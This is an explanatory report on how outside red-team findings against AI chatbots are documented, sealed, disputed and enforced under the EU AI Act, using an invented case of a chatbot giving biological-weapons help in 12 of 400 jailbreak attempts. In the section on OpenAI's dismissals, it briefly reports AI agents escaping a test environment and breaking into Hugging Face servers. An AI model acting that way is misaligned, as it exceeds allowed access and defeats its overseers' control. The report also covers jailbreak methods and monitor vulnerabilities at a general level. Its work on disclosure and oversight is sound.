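There is still little official guidance on documenting adversarial tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly excludes red-teaming from its guide, although much of the advice would suit the university team. The network advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, prompts and settings, to note whether safeguards were on, and to keep full logs of the answers and the grading. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 that covers only automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked by software. NIST observed that consistent practices for reproducibility "are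 only beginning to emerge", and expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote the three qualities the Code requires. Some of these practices may apply to many kinds of evaluation, but the more specific ones are for benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people.

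The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on guidance closer to what the team needs. Their specification on red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, entered preparation in April 2025. A second project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers the testing of text-generating systems, including by red-teaming, and will contain best practices for documentation. A working group has prepared a draft.

### What a flaw report should contain

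The most detailed proposal for outsiders is in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues that adapts practices from software security. They recommend that people report flaws on a standard form. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel say the form covers the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help recipients set priorities. For flaws in a model's outputs, they also recommend statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

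FLARE-AI, published in 2026, is a working version of such a form. Its designers consulted 49 experts and asked security researchers to try early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. The table combines the main fields of the 2025 and 2026 forms, filled in for the invented case.

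| Field | The university team's entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Four named researchers with no ties to the developer |
| System | Name of the chatbot and the version displayed; website, using paid accounts in one EU country |
| Time | 2 to 13 March, with the time of every attempt |
| Type of flaw | No known harm; someone with bad intent could use it; no child sexual abuse material |
| Description | The chatbot sometimes gives prohibited help with biological weapons |
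| Possible impact | Death or injury, if someone used the answers successfully |
| Policy violated | The developer's ban on help with biological weapons |
| Steps to reproduce | Exact prompts in order (sealed); web search off; system prompt and filters unknown |
| Statistics | 12 successes in 400 attempts, or 3 per cent (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.2), with a count for each approach |
| Evidence | All 400 answers, with the biologist's criteria and marks (sealed) |
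| Session identifiers | One for each conversation, so that the developer can find its own records |
| Tags | Biological risk; other developers' models possibly affected |
| Disclosure | Sent to the developer and a regulator; public summary planned in 90 days |

The laboratory can use entries such as "unknown" to decide what to ask the developer. The evidence includes the 388 failures so that a second biologist can use them to check whether the first applied the criteria consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often cannot correct problems with a success rate afterwards unless they have kept very detailed records.

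People who report flaws told FLARE-AI's designers that they wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a thorough one. The designers compromised by making only six of up to 30 fields compulsory. Steps to reproduce, statistics and session identifiers are all optional, so a report can meet the form's requirements even if nobody can reproduce the finding from it. The compulsory fields are enough for a lead, but a team that wants its finding to serve as supporting evidence should fill in the optional ones too.

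The central office in the 2025 proposal, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would route reports to developers, government agencies, hosting services and app makers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains that tags could let Meta subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model and a government agency subscribe to those about cybersecurity. FLARE-AI does some of this routing by sending a report to the recipients its author selects. It does not yet format reports for the AI Office, so the university team would have to submit its report there itself.

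### The danger of publishing a working attack

The details most useful to a laboratory are also useful to an attacker. If the team published its prompts, anyone could try them on the chatbot until the developer fixed it, and on other companies' models after that. Publishing the 12 answers would be dangerous even if every developer had fixed the flaw, because the biological information would be just as useful as before.

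Delaying publication reduces the risk of publishing the prompts. Longpre and Appel suggest that the coordination centre set a waiting period for sensitive flaws and consider developers' requests for more time. But if the answers contain what the biologist thinks they do, no waiting period would make them safe to publish. A delay is also less useful for open-weight models, since downloaded copies stay unpatched.

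One solution is to split the report. The team could publish the success rate, the dates, the kind of harm and the grading method, and send the prompts and answers under seal to an authority that can check them. Child-safety experts gave FLARE-AI's designers similar advice about sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess. They recommended sending the evidence to specialist authorities and leaving it out of the ordinary flaw report.

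Under the Code, one way a developer can already show that a finding is reproducible is to release it securely to the AI Office, and the same method would suit outsiders. Under Recital 4 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the AI Office keeps information that developers send under the Code confidential, in accordance with Article 78 of the AI Act. The recital does not mention unsolicited reports, so the team should ask how the Office would handle its file before sending it.

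The team could also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the contents. Anyone who later received the file could check that it was the one the team had submitted. The hash would not prove that the answers were genuine, but it would protect the team against the charge that it had later altered its evidence to strengthen it.

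Sealing prevents independent scientists from checking the most important evidence, so the public has to trust the authority. Other developers won't learn that their models have the same weakness unless the authority tells them. A collection of working attacks would also attract thieves, a danger that Longpre and colleagues raise in *FLARE-AI*. Their system does not store reports centrally, but an authority that intends to repeat tests has to keep the files. It therefore needs secure storage, staff who can run the tests, and biologists it trusts to read the answers.

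The strongest argument for publishing everything is that publicity makes slow developers act. Mindgard, for example, says that Moonshot ignored its emails and responded only after the BBC got in touch. But the attack did not have to be public for Moonshot to respond. A fixed date for publishing the summary can create much of the same pressure while the prompts and answers stay sealed, provided that the developer can't keep delaying it by asking for more time.

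## Why developers confirm, dispute or discourage outside findings

The developer can check the university team's report more easily than anyone else because it has the exact model, the filters and probably its own records of the team's conversations. It also has the most to lose if the finding is true, so a regulator should treat the developer's reply as well informed but not impartial.

### What a developer can do with a report

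The developer has five main options, and it can combine some of them.

| Response | What the developer gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm and fix | Trust from regulators and customers; the tester's help with the fix | Bad publicity; an admission that others can use against it |
| Fix silently | A safer product without the publicity | Accusations of a cover-up if the tester publishes |
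| Dispute | Time, and doubt about the tester | Embarrassment or a penalty if someone repeats the test |
| Ignore | No staff time spent | An open flaw, and a tester who goes to the press |
| Restrict the tester | No more findings from that account, which might belong to a real attacker | The appearance of retaliation; the loss of a useful critic |

When a developer confirms an outside finding and says it has fixed the problem, that claim may still need checking. In July and August 2026, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models. METR reported vulnerabilities in the older version it had examined. OpenAI replied that it had patched those that affected the system in use, and METR said it had not evaluated that claim, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*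 (2026).

A developer may also deny a finding honestly, because a real attack can fail by chance in a short re-run. Silence may mean only that the report is still in a queue. Suppose 1,000 people report jailbreaks in a month, and 30 of them have found something new and harmful. A quick check that passes 90 per cent of the good reports and 5 per cent of the bad ones would send specialists 27 good reports and about 49 bad ones, so most of the reports they read would still be bad.

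### When a false denial pays

Suppose instead that the developer repeats the test, finds that the attack works, and considers telling the regulator that it doesn't. Let G be the cost that a false denial avoids, such as lost sales and closer supervision. The regulator re-tests a disputed finding with probability r, and M is the penalty for a misleading denial, including the damage to the company's reputation. If a re-test always exposes a false denial, and the developer cares only about money, denial pays when

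G > rM

If G is €2 million and M is €10 million, the break-even value of r is 20 per cent. If the regulator re-tests one in ten disputed findings, the expected penalty is €1 million, so the developer gains an average of €1 million by lying. If it re-tests three in ten, the expected penalty is €3 million, so the developer loses an average of €1 million by lying.

Re-tests sometimes miss a real flaw. If a re-test exposes a false denial with probability d, denial pays when G > rdM. Suppose the regulator re-tests a quarter of disputed findings. By the earlier calculation, 50 attempts at an attack that works 3 per cent of the time give a d of about 0.78. The expected penalty is then €1.96 million, so denial still pays, but only slightly. With 99 attempts, d is 0.95 and the expected penalty is about €2.4 million, so denial no longer pays. But a developer that patches the flaw before denying it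 can push d close to zero, however many attempts the laboratory makes, unless the regulator can get the old version or the developer's records.

Under the model, findings of the most serious flaws also need re-testing most often, because G is likely to be largest for them. With r at 20 per cent and M at €10 million, the developer would admit a flaw with a G of €1 million but deny one with a G of €5 million. To deter that denial, the regulator would have to re-test such findings more than half the time or increase the penalty.

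Developers would have more reason to deny findings if a cautious regulator counted only the ones they admit, which nobody disputes. The regulator would drop every denied finding without a re-test, so r would be zero and denial would benefit a developer whenever G was above zero. G would also rise, because a finding would count against a company only if the company admitted it. If two developers each received 20 valid reports, and one admitted 16 while the other admitted 2, the more honest company would appear to have eight times as many flaws.

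Real companies deal with the same regulator repeatedly, and some of their employees would refuse to lie, so denial is less attractive than the model implies. The penalty must depend on what the company knew, or it would punish developers whose own re-runs happened not to reproduce the finding. In the EU, M can include a fine because the AI Act allows fines for misleading information. Governments could also lower G. According to Johnson, the 2025 proposal on flaw reporting recommends that they favour systems open to third-party evaluation when they buy AI.

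### What testers gain from alarming results

Testers are similarly tempted to exaggerate. If an inflated claim brings the tester a benefit B, and exposure would bring a loss L, exaggerating is worthwhile when B > rL. Re-testing therefore discourages false alarms as well as false denials.

For a security vendor, the benefit of a finding is new business. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, is one of the companies calling for more outside testing. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets make a reasonable case that outsiders notice what in-house teams miss, but they work for HackerOne and recommend the kind of service it sells. Campaign groups may gain attention and donations, academics may gain citations, and people who sue a developer may gain damages.

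None of these interests makes a finding false. The university team's 12 answers are just as harmful if one of the researchers hopes to start a security company. But an interest may affect which attempts testers report and how they describe them, so a regulator should ask for the failed attempts, the grading criteria and the source of the team's funding.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

On 27 December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The complaint included more than 100 pages of examples in which, the newspaper said, OpenAI's model had reproduced its articles. The newspaper was an outsider with a financial stake, as it had been negotiating with OpenAI over payment for its content. OpenAI said that during those talks the newspaper had mentioned seeing some copied text but had "repeatedly refused to share any examples".

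OpenAI partly confirmed the finding and partly disputed it. In January 2024 it called such copying a "rare bug" that it was trying to eliminate, but suggested that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts and picked the best results from many attempts (Insurance Journal, 2024). In a much harsher court filing that February, OpenAI alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples, and exploited a bug with deceptive prompts. The passage is quoted in a blog post, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

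The newspaper replied in March that the hacking claim was "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had simply prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its own articles, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times replies to OpenAI's motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (2024). Law360's *NY Times Says OpenAI Is 'Grandstanding' In Dismissal Bid* (2024) reports that the newspaper argued OpenAI's real grievance was what the investigation had exposed.

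Much of what the two sides said about the method can be true at once. Typing the opening of an article is not a sophisticated attack, but it could still take tens of thousands of attempts to fill 100 pages this way. The examples are evidence that the model could reproduce articles, but poor evidence of how often it did so for ordinary readers.

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on OpenAI's motion in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). The newspaper claimed, among other things, that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by their users, so it had to make a plausible case that users, and not only the newspaper itself, had obtained copied text. The defendants relied on a 1998 case that a legal publisher had lost because the only copier it could identify was its own lawyer. Stein found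 the newspaper's case stronger because its examples, together with "widely publicized" cases of copying by users, made it plausible that further evidence would emerge. He also noted that the newspaper had told the defendants about the infringement, which supported the inference that they knew of it.

Stein dismissed several other claims but let this one proceed. He did not decide whether the newspaper had manipulated ChatGPT, because at that stage a judge must assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

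The publishers later gained access to far better evidence than their own prompts. The newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the court eventually ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million with personal details removed. In July 2026, the newspaper and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

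The contributory infringement claim that the examples had supported ended in August 2026, for reasons unrelated to how the newspaper had obtained them. A Supreme Court decision about the internet provider Cox Communications had ruled out the publishers' theory, so they agreed to drop the claim, and Judge Stein dismissed it permanently (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). The main dispute, over whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on the articles, continues.

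In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the filing. The OpenAI expert's count works out to 1.2 per million conversations. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation in that time and the sample were typical, there would be about 1,200 verbatim reproductions a week. The count also depends on how the expert defined "verbatim".

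Law professor Matthew Sag formally supports neither party in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), but he sides with OpenAI on which evidence matters. He argues that courts should judge a model's outputs "under realistic conditions" when deciding whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. Stein had not ruled on that question by mid-November 2026. He had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

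Realistic conditions are different for biological weapons than for copied articles. A publisher loses readers if ordinary users can get its articles from a chatbot, so how often this happens in ordinary conversations is highly relevant to the harm. The university team is concerned about the rare person who wants a weapon and would deliberately manipulate the prompts. If the developer replied that nobody normally uses its chatbot this way, it would not address the risk from that person.

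The same litigation shows how undisclosed interests can damage a critic's case. On 6 October 2026 Stein barred a group of authors from relying on a study of "market dilution", the idea that AI-generated text floods the market for their books. He also struck out an expert report, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). OpenAI says it had complained to the court that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they funded the study.

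### Terms of service, account bans and bounties

The Times could afford a long dispute, but most outside testers depend on an account that the developer can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* examined the policies of seven developers in 2024 and found that terms of service generally prohibited the methods testers use, including jailbreaks. A tester who broke those terms could be sued, or could lose an account without explanation or appeal. The paper reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied films and other works. Replacing accounts cost testers hundreds of dollars, and bans could extend to their credit cards and email addresses.

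Developers have a good reason for terms that let them ban accounts for adversarial testing. An account that sends 400 requests for help with biological weapons looks the same whether it belongs to a university or a terrorist, and a developer that failed to close it would be negligent. But the terms also affect which findings a regulator sees. *A Safe Harbor* reports that outside testing was concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. Some researchers also had an incentive to avoid the most dangerous topics. A model may therefore have few reported flaws because it is safe or because its developer is quick to ban testers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, describe the terms as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

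In a bug bounty, the developer permits outside testing and pays for reports that follow its rules, which usually limit what testers may attack and when they may publish. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bounties, but their legal promises to testers mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Anthropic has since worked with HackerOne on a bounty for flaws in its AI.

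Security researchers usually agree to keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days, which gives the developer time to fix it. That delay is reasonable if it ends on a fixed date and the tester may still tell a regulator. If a bounty's confidentiality terms have no end date, or extend to regulators, the developer is in effect paying to keep the evidence secret. A regulator could ask developers for their bounty terms and how many valid reports they have received, including those they paid for but never published.

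### What US law allows

Testers may also worry about two American laws, even if they work elsewhere, because many leading developers are American. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. A developer might argue that the university team exceeded its access by breaking the terms of service, although *A Safe Harbor* notes that the law is complicated for attacks on AI models. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software.

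The position under the second law became clearer in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption. The Librarian of Congress refused, partly on the ground that they didn't need one. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the Copyright Office's view, three common techniques do not by themselves breach section 1201:

- using jailbreak prompts
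- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests

Other techniques, such as breaking encryption, may still breach it. The Office's view also does not affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but testing for bias or toxic language may not count as security research. HackerOne has pressed the department to explain how its policy applies to AI, according to CyberScoop. The policy applies only to prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

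The university team probably faces little risk of a lawsuit, since a company that sued academics for reporting a biological danger would attract terrible publicity. But even a small risk of an expensive case may deter a researcher without a university's lawyers.

### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor* proposed that developers make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue them or threaten to. It would treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive the terms of service that forbid such testing. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeal to anyone it suspended, and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly.

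In return, testers would stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, and avoid harming users or looking at their data. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. The promises would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so they would cover the university team's test.

One objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. *A Safe Harbor* answers that the protection depends on what testers did, which a court can examine afterwards, so malicious use would remain as risky as before. That answer is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account bans, because the developer has to decide while the requests are arriving and can't take back a dangerous answer. The paper also suggests that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access. This would help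 the university team more than a lone hobbyist, and companies might choose only friendly partners, as the paper acknowledges.

A company's promise also can't protect a tester from prosecution, and some requests, particularly for certain images, may themselves be crimes. The 2025 follow-up proposal went further and sought to require developers to offer safe harbours.

OpenAI read a draft and almost immediately adopted part of the idea, extending its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Still, none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*.

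In January 2026 HackerOne launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026), a standard safe harbour that organisations can adopt for their own AI systems. An organisation that adopts it waives the terms of service that would interfere with good-faith research, and promises not to sue testers or report them, even if they bypass its technical protections. But the statement contains no explicit promise to restore a suspended account. It also applies only to research "reported to us", so it might not cover a team that went straight to a regulator. The university team would meet this condition because it also sent its report to the developer. The EU's Code of Practice also has a clause against retaliation towards some outside evaluators.

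### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators often depend on a developer's employees to explain what they are looking at. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact between employees and outside evaluators. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

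OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publicly describe what the researchers had done.

Korbak said he was told that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and that he received no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers' letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting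 safety above its near-term interests. They also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

According to EconoTimes, the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

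Both accounts could be partly right. An employee can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share or how. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and disappearing messages make it harder for a company to check what its employees have shared. But because OpenAI has not said what information was involved, outsiders cannot judge whether the rule was reasonable or the punishment fair.

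Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make employees afraid to talk to outside evaluators. Employees are among the few people who can tell an evaluator that a company's denial is false or that a patch doesn't work, so a false denial would be less likely to be exposed. A regulator with the power to demand documents could ask OpenAI which policy each researcher broke, and ask METR what Korbak had told it.

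## How an outside finding can lead to enforcement under the EU AI Act

If the developer denies the university team's finding, the team may want to take it to the European Commission, which can demand the company's records. Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act set out the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, and the Commission has "exclusive powers" to enforce them, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. It works through the AI Office, whose enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

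A researcher with no connection to the developer has no dedicated channel for a complaint about a general-purpose model. The Commission has opened three reporting channels, but one excludes complaints about such models and the other two are for people or companies with a particular connection to the developer. The researcher can still reach the AI Office indirectly, by the routes in the table.

| Route | Who can use it | What they have to show |
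|---|---|---|
| Complaint about an AI system (Article 85) | Anyone who gives their name | The country concerned and a detailed description of the alleged breach |
| Complaint about a general-purpose model (Article 89(2)) | Named companies that have built an AI system on the model | That they qualify, and enough facts and reasons to assess the alleged breach |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider, who can stay anonymous | A suspected breach of the Act |
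| National request (Article 88(2)) | National market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow the rules | That they need the Commission's help with their own tasks, and that the request is proportionate |
| Monitoring (Article 89(1)) | The AI Office itself | No set threshold |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |

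### Complaints and whistleblowing

The team would probably try the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* first, because any person or organisation can use it. It is based on Article 85, which allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain to the relevant authority. But the tool excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the articles that require a developer to test its model and reduce systemic risks.

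The team could complain about the chatbot instead of the model. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose makers also developed the underlying model, so this chatbot probably falls under its supervision. The team would have to name a rule for AI systems that the chatbot had broken. Those rules mainly concern banned practices, high-risk uses such as recruitment, and transparency, and twelve answers about biological weapons probably breach none of them. This kind of complaint would better suit a different outside finding, such as evidence that a system manipulates people in a way the Act bans.

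The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints under Articles 53 to 55. Only downstream providers, meaning companies that have built an AI system on a general-purpose model, can use the channel. For example, a firm in Portugal that sells a tutoring app running on the developer's model could complain and attach the university team's report as evidence.

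A downstream provider that files a complaint would have to accuse its own supplier by name. According to PPC Land, the supplier can access the complaint file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file. A firm worried about the model can switch to another one more easily than it can complain. Researchers who released a small product of their own might technically qualify as a downstream provider, but the Commission could regard that as a pretext.

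The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions through an inbox. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). None of the four researchers has such a connection to the developer. A contractor like David Relman, the microbiologist who can't name the chatbot he tested, might qualify, but he would first need legal advice about his confidentiality agreement. An employee could use the tool to support the researchers' finding, for instance by telling the AI Office that the developer had reproduced the attack before denying it.

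### National authorities and the AI Office's own monitoring

A national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where that is "necessary and proportionate" to help the authority with its own tasks. If the team got similar answers from the tutoring app, it could report the app to the Portuguese authority. That authority can't enforce the rules for the app's underlying model, so it would have a reason to involve the Commission. It would have less reason to do so for the developer's own chatbot if the AI Office already supervises that chatbot.

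The team's simplest option is to write to the AI Office. Under Article 89(1), the Office can monitor whether developers comply with the Act, including whether they keep to approved codes of practice. According to Recital 162, reproduced by Springlex, it can also investigate possible breaches on its own initiative, so it can use the team's report as a lead without a formal complaint.

The Act gives someone who sends the Office an ordinary letter no right to a decision on it, and sets no deadline for the Office to assess it. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size can't re-run every jailbreak that arrives by email, so a report with exact prompts and a count for each approach is more likely to get attention than a longer one without them.

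### How the scientific panel can issue an alert

The team could also try to persuade the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The team can find all the members on the Commission's page *AI Act Scientific Panel*. They include the biosecurity specialists Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, and Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, which ran the jailbreak tests of July 2026 described earlier.

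Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. It can do so when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

"Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, so the panel does not have to wait for a second laboratory to reproduce the finding or for anyone to be hurt. A "concrete identifiable risk" is harder to show. The threat is identifiable from the 12 answers, but how concrete it is depends on whether they are accurate and what they add to information that people can already find. The "Union level" requirement should be easier to meet for a chatbot on sale throughout the EU, because anyone in any member state could try the same attack.

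The other ground could matter for a model that the law does not yet treat as one of the most capable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert can lead the Commission to designate such a model as having systemic risk. The developer would then have to carry out the testing and risk reduction that Article 55 requires. A jailbreak alone would be poor evidence for designation, but an outside test might reveal surprisingly strong abilities as well as weak safeguards.

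The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Panel members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do at any time and on their own initiative.
2. If they want more evidence, the panel can hold hearings with outsiders. At least three members must ask for one, and the chair may then have the panel's secretariat organise it.
3. A simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, votes to issue the alert.
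4. The panel sends the AI Office the alert through a secure interface, with the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and its reasons.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the information arrives. Two weeks is probably long enough to read the university team's report and decide to question the developer, but short for a careful re-test.

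A hearing would let the researchers explain their method to the panel directly. The Commission has to publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so the researchers should leave their prompts and the chatbot's answers out of the discussion. The panel could send those through the secure interface instead.

Panel members can also seek evidence without issuing an alert. A member the Commission has put in charge of a task can ask for an information request to be sent to a developer if at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, agree. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. This may be the more realistic option for a finding that most of the panel thinks is plausible but supported by little evidence.

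No qualified alert had become public by 6 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work in some detail but does not mention one. The panel could have issued an alert privately, since the 2025 regulation does not list alerts among the material to be published. But it probably hasn't, since it first met in person on 23 November, when members were still defining the scope of their initial work on biological and other risks.

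### Questions, then the Commission's own test

Under Article 91 the Commission can request documents and information from a developer. It does not have to establish a breach first, so a credible outside finding can be reason enough to ask. In the invented case the AI Office might ask for:

- the developer's own tests of the model's answers about biological weapons, including the grading criteria
- its records of the team's conversations between 2 and 13 March
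- a list of changes to the model and its filters since then

An information request also makes a false denial riskier. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for supplying misleading information if it falsely denies the finding in reply to an Article 91 request, but not if it does so only in a press statement. The AI Office can therefore get better evidence by asking the developer to repeat its denial in a formal reply.

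If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can test the model itself. activeMind.legal's *Article 92* lists two permitted purposes. The first is to check the developer's compliance where the information the Office has gathered is insufficient. The second is to investigate the systemic risks of the most capable models, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The words "in particular" leave room for an investigation without an alert. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

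Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the developer may have to provide access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the computers that host it. The European Commission's request can also include every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must make sure that no technical or other limits seriously hinder the evaluation.

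This would solve several problems with re-running a chatbot test from the outside. Evaluators could send the team's prompts to the model with the filters switched off, to find out whether a patch had fixed the model or only blocked some inputs. They could set a minimum connection speed and make thousands of attempts instead of 50. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of the tests where necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the evaluators' prompts and block them before the test was over.

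The regulation doesn't expressly mention earlier versions of a model. The Commission has to specify in its decision which components it wants, so in the invented case it should ask for the version that was on sale in March, along with the filters and hidden instructions used at the time.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer or any other AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, might therefore face questions about his independence if he applied. The four university researchers have no such contracts, but they would be checking their own finding, so the developer could object to their appointment. The Commission would do better to choose someone else.

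### Measures the Commission can request

Article 93, in the European Commission's online edition, allows the Commission to ask a developer to do three kinds of things, where "necessary and appropriate":

- take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
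- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

This concern must come from an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission can't use its power to request risk reduction on the basis of the university team's report alone, even if the 12 answers are alarming. It has to do its own test or have its experts do one, and the team's report can help it decide what to test. This condition doesn't apply to restricting or withdrawing a model, although that is a more drastic step and a court would probably expect strong evidence for it.

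The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In the invented case, the developer might promise to block the approach that worked 60 per cent of the time and re-test the model every month.

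An outside finding would be much stronger evidence if the developer had made a binding promise to block a particular kind of attack. A jailbreak is normally only indirect evidence of a breach, but such a promise concerns the product itself, so outsiders can check whether the developer has kept it by repeating the attack. If the attack still worked, the developer would have to explain why.

### Fines and emergency orders

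Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

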